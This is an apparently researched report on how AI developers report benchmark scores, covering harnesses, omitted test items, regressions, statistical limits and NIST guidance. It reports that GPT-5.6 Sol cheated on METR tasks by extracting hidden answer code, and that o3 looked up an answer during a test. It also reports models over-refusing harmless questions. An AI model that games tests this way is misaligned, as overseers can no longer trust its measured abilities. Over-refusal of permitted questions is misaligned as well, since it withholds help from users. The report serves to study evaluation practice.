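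Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's gains. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. This made the gain look like 92 points, but it was 55 when both models used the same harness, which is still very large. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so a near-perfect score doesn't by itself show that Astra is ahead of its rivals.

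The harness also matters in programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bugs in open-source programs. Epoch AI reports that changing the agent's harness, which it calls the scaffold, moved scores on this test by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer that ran its new model in the best harness and its old one in the worst could therefore report a gain larger than the hypothetical six-point gain, even if the model had not improved.

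Score differences between test setups tend to be smaller on simpler tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could account for that range.

Even a small change in method matters when models have similar scores. In the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, which it obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step. The other models in the comparison did not get that prompt. According to Chan, GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others, which reduces its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompt for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had answered without it.

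A developer may also revise scores after publishing them. TNW, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after the launch. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back, and lowered a rival's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78% before raising it to 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a developer rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Some of the edits also favoured Anthropic's models. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would help readers tell which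 explanation applies.

### Leaving out test items

For its models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It left out 23 because they didn't run on its computers. If a model solves a share s of the 477, the lowest possible score on all 500 assumes that it would have failed all 23 missing problems, and the highest assumes that it would have solved them:

lowest = 477s / 500

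highest = (477s + 23) / 500

The two bounds are always 4.6 points apart. A model with a published score of 70% would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set. OpenAI also left out 23 problems when it tested GPT-4.1, and it reported the lower bound. The published score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. The upper bound, which counts them as successes, is 56.7%.

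Missing questions affect a comparison between two models more than they affect a single model's score, because one model might have solved all of them and the other none. If the invented pair had both skipped the same 4.6% of questions, a six-point gain on the rest could mean a gain of anywhere from 1.1 to 10.3 points on the full test.

The true effect is probably much smaller than the bounds allow. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one run elsewhere. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving out the 16 problems changes the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

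OpenAI used one fixed set of problems for all its runs and excluded the rest for a technical reason, so the omission doesn't look like selection. Excluding different problems for each model would have been more suspicious. A comparison with another company's model may still be slightly unfair. Anthropic ran 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later fixed the rest so that it could run all 500.

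### Choosing how to count cheating

The scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness.

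| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Sol's cheating attempts can be treated in the same three ways as the invented pair's refusals, but here the highest result is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as successes gives the highest figure, which partly measures how well Sol can defeat a test and is therefore a poor guide to how long a job Sol could be given. Counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval.

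METR normally counts cheating as failure. OpenAI did the same in 2025 when it tested o3 with web access on Humanity's Last Exam and a monitoring model caught o3 looking up an answer. METR reported all three of its results for Sol, not just the 11.3 hours produced by its usual rule, and warned that none was a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so its conclusion depends to some extent on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

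### False scores and misleading ones

A false score credits a model with something it didn't do. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the case of IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The test environment had mistakenly included each program's full history, and the model had copied the fixes from it. An outside developer found the error by examining the test environment, and a correct rerun would also have exposed it.

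Rerunning an evaluation under the same conditions won't reveal that an accurate score is misleading. Astra, for example, would presumably score close to 99.9% again with the Provider Adapter. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center tested GPT-5.4 on this harder programming benchmark with OpenAI's own Codex agent and reproduced OpenAI's numbers. This is good evidence that the scores were accurate, but not that OpenAI would have published worse ones.

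Epoch AI made a broader check of this kind. It compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for eight models:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
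| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The evidence against large exaggerations is convincing, because a developer that had added ten points to its score would have stood out.

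The check is less informative about small exaggerations, because with these standard errors a difference must reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Mistral's figure came from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That could be due to chance or to slightly better settings. A paired comparison of the results on each question might show which.

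Epoch AI checked only one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. That multiple-choice test is easy to run, so it leaves less room for differences in method than a test of agents does. The check also covers only scores that someone had chosen to report or endorse, so a developer could pass it while hiding poor results on other tests.

### Innocent reasons for leaving a result out

Developers have good reasons to omit results. An announcement has limited space, some tests no longer distinguish between models, some are faulty, some cost too much to run, and some results could help an attacker. Readers usually can't see why a developer left a result out. Most benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements, so readers also have no standard list to check for omissions. But each reason has consequences that readers can check.

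| Stated reason | Evidence that supports it | Evidence of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of space | The result is in the system card or a linked table | The result is nowhere |
| The test has become too easy | The leading models' scores are within the margin of error | Rivals still score clearly higher |
| The test is faulty | The developer publishes an audit and drops the test for every model | The developer drops the test only when its model loses |
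| Security | The developer withholds the method but gives the score, or lets an outsider confirm it | The developer publishes high scores on the same test and withholds low ones |
| Cost | The developer never ran the test | The developer ran the test and kept the result |

OpenAI's stated reasons for moving away from SWE-bench Verified hold up fairly well. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

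After OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI continued to run it for some months, until the scores were too high to be useful. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results of September 1, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol was third with 96.2%, a gap of four problems out of 500. By then, OpenAI had little reason to leave the test out to hide a losing score.

Outsiders can also run the tests a developer left out. If the developer's choice of tests was unrelated to the results, the model's average gain should be about the same on the omitted tests as on the published ones. In the example with real strengths and weaknesses, rerunning all fifteen tests would show an average gain of about 3.3 points on the six published tests and an average loss of about 2.2 points on the nine omitted ones.

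Medical researchers call the same problem outcome switching, in which a trial's report omits planned measures or adds new ones without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the researchers' original plans and found that 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. Readers of an AI announcement seldom have a plan to check it against.

### Omissions that make a model look weaker

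Selective reporting can also make a model, often a competitor's, look worse than it is. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found results for both. Chan doesn't think Anthropic acted unreasonably, because official scores for GPT-4 Turbo were hard to find. Chan also judged from experience that Opus was slightly better. Even so, readers of the announcement would have underestimated OpenAI's current model.

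A tester can also underestimate a model by accident. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 companies that host it. The Decoder reports that accuracy was around 80% with the best host and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted errors as failures for this experiment. Someone who tested the model through only one of the bad hosts, and didn't name it, would have published a score that was far too low.

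Developers have a reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score may delay a model's release. Chan argues that OpenAI's analysis of one such test understated the risk. The test measured whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and students at three. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect because it treated the stages as five separate tests and applied a stricter standard to each.

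The stricter standard is sensible for five unrelated questions, since any one of them might produce a false alarm, but someone building a weapon has to complete all five stages. Suppose the improvement at each stage were 1.8 standard errors. With five separate tests, each result would need to reach about 2.6, so none would be significant. The sum of the five improvements would be 4.0 standard errors above zero if the stages were independent, or 2.3 if the results had a correlation of 0.5, both above the usual threshold of 1.96. Chan could dispute the conclusion because OpenAI published the results for each stage.

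## How floor metrics can be kept visible

To report more than "70% to 76%", the invented developer could follow a procedure with five steps:

1. Before the run, name the floor metrics, including any slices, and set a limit for each.
2. Fix the baseline by recording the old model's exact version, settings and harness.
3. Run both models on the same items and keep the result for each item.
4. Publish every line beside the headline score, including the lines on which the new model failed.
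5. If the developer releases the model despite a failure, record who approved the exception, when and why.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a stricter version. If the new model fails on any slice, the developer keeps the old one, and a repaired model has to pass on a fresh set of items.

### Absolute limits and limits on change

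An absolute limit applies to the new model's own result, for example that it refuses at most 15% of harmless questions. A limit on change applies to the difference from the baseline, for example that the new model refuses at most 2 percentage points more than the old one. A hypothetical new model that refuses 10%, up from the old model's 5%, meets the absolute limit but exceeds the limit on change.

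GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, the software company's advice to its own teams, gives two examples of absolute limits: at least 85% of a feature's explanations should be technically correct, and 95% of responses should arrive within 3 seconds. GitLab bases such limits on what users expect, but says a team may have to wait for feedback before setting one for a new kind of metric.

An absolute limit can allow scores to decline slowly. Pan's *Eval Differential as Branch Protection* describes a team that required every change to its prompts to score above 0.85 on a fixed set of questions. Over six weeks the average fell from 0.93 to 0.87, and every change passed. Pan recommends comparing each change with the version just before it, slice by slice, and ignoring differences within the usual variation between runs. Pan would keep absolute limits for a few promises to users, such as those about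 refusal rate and response time.

Pan's remedy might not have caught this decline either. If the team made 40 changes a week, a rate Pan mentions, the average loss per change was 0.00025, far too small to detect.

The same thing can happen with model releases if the developer compares each release only with the one before. Suppose the limit is a loss of 2 points, the tests are so large that chance is negligible, and each release is 1.5 points worse than the last. Every release passes, and after eight of them the model has lost 12 points. If the original model were kept as the baseline, the second release would fail, with a loss of 3 points. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a budget for the total loss, which successive releases use up.

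Comparing a release only with a fixed baseline can hide a recent regression. If a score rises from 70% to 90% and then falls to 75%, the latest release still looks like an improvement on the original. Developers therefore need to compare each release with both the fixed baseline and the previous release.

### The non-inferiority rule

A measured loss of one point could be a real loss of three, so the limit needs a rule that allows for chance. Medical researchers use one called non-inferiority when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not meaningfully worse than the usual one. The unfavourable end of the 95% interval has to stay within the permitted loss, which they call the margin. For a metric where higher is better, such as accuracy, the new model passes if

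change − 1.96 × standard error ≥ −margin.

For a metric where lower is better, such as refusals of harmless questions, it passes if

change + 1.96 × standard error ≤ margin.

Developers can easily reverse the non-inferiority rule by mistake and block a release only if the data prove a loss larger than the margin, which a small test rarely does. Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules for a model that has really lost 20 points, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The reversed rule allows the release 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule allows it less than 0.1% of the time.

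They also simulated a model with 32 slices, one of which had lost 2.2 points when the limit was 2. The mistaken rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the slice was only 0.2 points over the limit.

The non-inferiority margin should be the largest loss that doesn't matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. The paper also counts a non-inferior method as more efficient if it uses less of some resource. By that definition, a developer could claim an improvement for a non-inferior model that costs less than the old one, even if it scores no higher.

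Margins for different outcomes aren't comparable. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) presents its 2-point margin as tighter than the 8-point margin in CAP-IT, a clinical trial of lower doses and shorter courses of treatment. But 2 points can be a lax margin when the starting rate is low. It is a small change to an accuracy of 70%. OpenAI measured a 0.2% rate of successful prompt injections for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a 2-point margin would have let that rate rise to 2.2%, eleven times as high.

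### The finished report

Suppose the invented developer had set a margin of 2 points for accuracy, for refusals and for calibration error, and an absolute limit of $0.30 per question for cost. Its report would look like this:

| | Old model | New model | Change in points (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (headline) | 70% | 76% | +6 (+3.4 to +8.6) | Fall of 2 | Pass |
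| Right answers, medical | 80% | 68% | −12 (−20 to −4) | Fall of 2 | Fail, limit broken |
| Right answers, all other subjects | 68.9% | 76.9% | +8 (+5.3 to +10.7) | Fall of 2 | Pass |
| Harmless questions refused | 5% | 10% | +5 (+2.7 to +7.3) | Rise of 2 | Fail, limit broken |
| Calibration error | 1.3 | 5.1 | +3.8 (roughly +1 to +7) | Rise of 2 | Fail, not proven either way |
| Cost per question | $0.10 | $0.25 | +$0.15 | $0.30 | Pass |
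| Old model's right answers lost | | 60 of 700 | | None set | For information |

The medical and refusal lines fail clearly, because even the favourable end of each interval is beyond the limit. The refusal interval is calculated as if the two runs were independent, because the developer didn't record how many questions both models refused. Whatever the overlap, the unfavourable end would be between +6.4 and +7.4, so the line would still fail.

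The interval for the change in calibration error extends both below and above the 2-point limit. The new model therefore fails, because the developer had to show that the rise was no more than 2 points. Cost is two and a half times as high but passes because the developer chose an absolute limit.

The medical test was too small for its limit. Had the new model gained nine medical questions and lost nine, the interval would have run from about −8 to +8, and it would have failed without any sign of a loss. The number of questions that gives an equally good model a 90% chance of passing is about

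n = d × (1.96 + 1.28)² / margin²,

where d is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other is not. For the invented pair d is 18%, both in medicine and overall, so n is about 4,700. Even on the full 1,000 questions, an equally good model would pass only about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small models that recognise handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points, and every proposed replacement failed. All of them failed again in a follow-up, after further training had raised average accuracy. A developer should do this calculation before the run, and either collect more questions or openly widen the limit. If a slice is too small, Pan advises publishing its result for information only.

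### Averages, minimums and pass^k

Total accuracy is already a weighted average. Medical questions make up a tenth of the test, so the net gain is 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × 8 = 6 points. If the new model had got every medical question wrong, its total would still have been 69.2%, less than one point below the old model's. The average sets no minimum for medical accuracy, because gains on other questions can offset losses on medical ones.

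A composite score that also includes refusals, calibration and cost has the same fault. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify avoids it when testing product changes. A change has to improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, and pass every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played.

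Reporting the worst change across slices stops a gain in one subject from offsetting a loss in another. Comparing each model's lowest score can miss the loss. The old model's lowest score was 68.9%, on everything except medicine, and the new model's is 68.0%, on medicine. Those scores differ by only 0.9 points, but medicine fell by 12. The worst change is also sensitive to chance. With 20 independent slices of 100 questions each and no real change, the worst slice would show an average loss of about 8 points.

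Pass^k, the rule that all k attempts must succeed, applies the idea of a minimum to repeated attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer-service agents. The tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all successes:

[c × (c − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)] / [n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)]

The score is the average over all tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, a task contributes (8 × 7) / (10 × 9), or 62%.

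A tester can't get pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this shortcut requires independent runs, and it also requires tasks of equal difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench's retail tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the eight-attempt figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

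Model rankings can depend heavily on the choice of metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single attempt but second on pass^20, at 46.9%.

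The paper's pass^20 figures somewhat overstate the share of tasks that models complete in all 20 runs. GPT-5.2 did so on 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%), but its listed score is 11.75%. The paper's estimator differs from τ-bench's and presumably gives partial credit for 19 successes out of 20.

Pass^k is an average over tasks, so an agent could become unreliable at every medical task while its overall score rose. Developers who set a floor on reliability therefore need one for each category of task as well as one for the overall score.

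### Many floors at once

Suppose a developer sets 20 floors whose results are independent, and an alarm goes off when a loss is statistically significant. If each alarm has a 5% chance of going off for an unchanged model, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Requiring proof of no unacceptable loss on all 20 creates the opposite problem. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all of them is

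0.9²⁰ = 12%.

In practice, floors measured on the same model tend to move together, which makes both figures less extreme.

Dividing the 5% among the 20 alarms lowers the overall rate of false alarms to about 5%, but each alarm then misses more real losses. This is why the mistaken rule did worse with more slices in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, releasing the bad model in 93% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32.

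The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of floors. A model that breaks a limit can be released only if it passes that limit's test by chance, and adding more floors doesn't make that more likely. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues that experimenters often correct for guardrails anyway, which makes their tests needlessly strict. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, they should divide the 5% significance level by two rather than twelve.

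Setting many floors requires larger tests. For an unchanged model to have a 90% chance of passing all 20, it must have a 99.5% chance of passing each one, which takes about twice as many questions per floor as a 90% chance would. The invented pair would need about 9,300 questions per floor.

A developer can also require proof for only a few floors. Spotify has a separate class of deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, which block a change only if they get significantly worse. An AI developer could apply the same rule to its less important slices, as long as the report shows which rule applies to each line.

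### Tuning, saturation and running costs

A developer that measures the same floor at every release may train its models to pass that test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, an internal set of requests that break xAI's policy. Reuse makes the two models easier to compare, but it also gives a developer repeated chances to improve the model's responses to only those requests. Nothing in the card suggests that xAI did this. A developer can guard against it by withholding some test items from the people who train the model, and by retesting both models whenever it replaces items.

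Testing many candidates on the same items also weakens a floor. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly over the limit. A developer that released any passing candidate would have released a bad one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates cut this rate to 3.0%.

A floor is saturated when nearly every model passes it easily. If the old and new models both answer 99.5% of a set of simple medical questions correctly, the floor can't show whether the new model has become worse at difficult diagnoses. The developer then needs to add harder questions, but the easy ones are still worth keeping because a fall from 99.5% would be a serious warning.

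Running the old model as well as the new one also costs money. At the invented prices, the two together cost $0.35 per question, so 4,700 medical questions would cost about $1,650. Twenty floors with 9,300 questions each would cost about $65,000, not counting the cost of writing the questions and grading the answers. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a small company might be able to afford only a few floors. Storing the old model's answers would save the $0.10 per question cost of running that model again.

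### Justified trades

Some losses are worth accepting. The rise in refusals, for example, could be reasonable if the new model also refused many more harmful requests. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models against o3 and o4-mini, it found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. These refusals avoided false statements but made the models less useful.

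If the developer expects such a trade-off, it can include the terms in the limit. It might allow refusals of harmless questions to rise by up to 8 points, provided that refusals of harmful requests rise by at least 10. The new invented model would meet the first condition, since the unfavourable end of its interval is +7.3. If it also refused 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, up from 75%, the interval for that increase would be about +12 to +18, so it would meet the second condition too.

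If nobody foresaw the trade-off, the developer can make an exception after seeing the results. The failed line stays in the table, followed by the name of the person who approved the release, the reason and a date for reviewing the exception. An exception for the medical line might state that clinics will stay on the old model until the next release. Customers could then see the decision and disagree with it, which they couldn't do if the developer reported only a weighted average.

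### Preregistration

Readers can check that a developer set its limits before the run only if it recorded them publicly or with a third party at the time. Preregistration means filing the plan in advance, usually in a public archive that timestamps it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. The evaluator registers the goals, methods and planned analysis at the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, and explains every departure from the plan in the final report. The registration can be private, which would suit a developer that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model.

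There is little sign of preregistration in public records. None of the 635 benchmarks covered by Reuel and colleagues had a link to a preregistration. This doesn't prove that nobody preregisters, because the median benchmark had only about 11% of its fields filled in, and the researchers deliberately left plans made before a run to separate registries.

Some researchers preregister their evaluations. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered a model's evaluation on October 1, 2026, with four criteria for success. Li later decided to release a different model and amended the plan before that model had made any predictions on the test. In the amendment, Li disclosed that three design choices had drawn on the first model's results on the same test, so readers know to treat the second result with more caution.

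A dishonest developer could run the test in private and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by registering a test for models that aren't out yet. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. This works well for outsiders, but a developer would have to register its limits before it had a version of the new model to test, and outsiders would still have to trust the developer about when it first had one.

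Too many amendments can make a registration hard to use. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), which recommends registering evaluations and keeping negative results, logged 147 amendments to its own plan. This openness is admirable, but few readers will check that many changes. Registering a limit also doesn't make it sensible. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes that registration doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

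### Limits and regressions that developers have published

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set numerical limits for releasing a model. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The post calls these limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. The honesty limit is lenient, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet it.

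The post also criticises how xAI applied the limits. xAI argued that the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, were no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The limit had no exemption for coding models. According to the post, xAI also didn't state whether the model had met the limit on restricted queries. In its later *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI expects to make significant changes as its models become more capable. Each model's report therefore needs to name the version of the limits that applied to it.

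*Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reports that Google disclosed in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had regressed from Gemini 2.0 Flash by 4.1% and 9.6% on two automated safety tests. If Google had set a limit in advance, readers would have known whether it considered regressions of that size acceptable before it saw the results.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card also lists changes from an earlier model without the rates behind them. For example, it lists a change of −0.08% for "Unjustified-refusals". The minus sign probably marks a slight loss, because the test is described as measuring the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts safely, but the label makes it look like a small drop in unjustified refusals. Printing both models' rates beside the change would make clear which reading is right.

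## What standards, laws and outside testers ask for

Probably no standard or law now in force would have required the invented developer to publish more than "70% to 76%". The technical standards are voluntary, and the laws on advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophic risks. But several of them ask for something close to one of the missing numbers, and a large customer could make some of those requests conditions of purchase.

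### NIST AI 800-2

On January 30, 2026, NIST released a draft guide to running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for the technical staff of organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and asks for comments by March 31. No final version seems to have appeared by late November.

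The last of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's comment on the draft goes through its three practices:

- Practice 3.1 concerns statistical analysis. Evaluators should give a confidence interval or standard error with each score, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.
- Practice 3.2 concerns sharing details and data. Evaluators should "consider" reporting item-level results as well as totals. The draft also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice.
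- Practice 3.3 asks for qualified claims, which don't go beyond what the benchmark tested.

Under practice 3.1, the invented developer would report 76%, give or take 2.6 points. Under practice 3.3, it would claim that the new model correctly answered 76% of 1,000 harmless questions on one attempt each, not that the model "knows more". Practice 3.2 would make the biggest difference. If the developer published item-level results for both models, anyone could count the 60 lost answers, and the refusals if the harness had labelled them. But the practice only asks developers to "consider" publishing item-level results, and readers could not identify regressions from the new model's results alone.

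The draft treats cost as a matter of test design. Smith explains that higher reasoning effort can inflate a model's performance, so evaluators need to control what they spend. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a 500,000 weighted-token limit on an agent's combined input and output. If an output token counted five times as much as an input token, an agent that read 100,000 tokens could write 80,000 before it reached the limit. Giving every agent the same limit makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much each agent used. One might finish after 50,000 weighted tokens and another after 490,000.

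The Princeton researchers point out that the draft doesn't cover calibration. It doesn't ask evaluators to obtain an agent's confidence and compare it with the results, and the researchers want NIST to add this. They also want developers to say whether a claim applies to an agent that works with a person or one that works alone. An accuracy of 90% may be far too low for an agent working alone, even if it is enough when someone checks the work.

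Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to report performance separately by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. They made the request in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers of different races to different areas. Its staff found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

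NFHA also warns that an evaluation can break when a provider withdraws the model used as the judge. Anyone who tracks regressions therefore has to keep the answers from earlier models they tested, so that the replacement judge can grade those too.

The groups ask NIST to "require" several of these things, but the guidance is voluntary, so developers could ignore it even if NIST accepted every request.

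NIST has since moved on to uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could do without it. On November 24 it published a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the US government has also added to the name of the NIST centre responsible for this work, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An uplift study typically compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only a search engine. It can show that a model is useful or dangerous, but it can't show that the previous model was better unless the testers add a group that uses the previous model.

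### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide in July 2026. The guide builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside testers who run existing automated tests. It does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester who finds a regression gets no advice on how to report it. It also leaves out refusal testing, which it classes as a test of safeguards, and the problems specific to testing agents, where most vetoes occur.

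Refusals can be an obstacle to measuring the upper limit of a model's ability, so testers may have to revise their prompts until the model refuses less. The guide asks testers to record each revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A careful log would show how often the model refused before and after each change. Testers who never revise their prompts would have nothing to log, and the model's refusals could stay hidden in the score.

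The guide also mentions calibration, but only of the automatic grader, which can mark every answer correctly even when the model being tested is badly overconfident. Its discussion of cost similarly concerns the tester's own budget, and it advises testers to choose a number of questions and attempts that balances statistical precision against expense. The Network considers it an open question whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

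Its advice is that testers should always score every model by the same rules, but may use different prompts if the aim is to get the best out of each model. Different prompts can hide regressions. Suppose the invented developer had spent a month refining prompts for the new model but used last year's prompts for the old one. Some of the six-point gain would then come from the prompts, which might also hide some lost answers. A reader would need to know how much effort went into prompting each model, as well as whether the scoring was the same.

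### NIST's template for model documentation

A third NIST document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides a template for describing a model to the public. NIST published the draft, NIST AI 300-1, in July 2026. It plans to send the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, so the template could eventually become part of an international standard. That standard would also be voluntary. In the draft, "shall" only marks what a developer must do to claim that it conforms.

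The basic template has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required, so a document with no test results could conform. A more detailed version, the default profile, recommends an evaluation section with methods and results, but a developer can omit it and still claim conformity.

In the default profile, the fields closest to the missing numbers are these:

- **Regressions.** An optional change log covers changes after deployment, so the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would belong there. No field asks for a comparison with the previous model. The profile does recommend that developers disclose performance limits that their tests have revealed and that users might not expect. The invented model's 12-point fall in medicine would surely qualify.
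- **Refusals.** Developers may describe how they trained a model to refuse harmful requests. This is a description of the training, and the profile doesn't ask how often the model refuses.
- **Vetoes.** Filters are outside the draft's scope, because it defines a model as its architecture and parameters only.
- **Calibration.** An optional field covers confidence intervals. These express the tester's uncertainty about the score, whereas calibration concerns the model's confidence in its answers.
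- **Cost.** A field on payments covers whether users have to pay, how and to whom.

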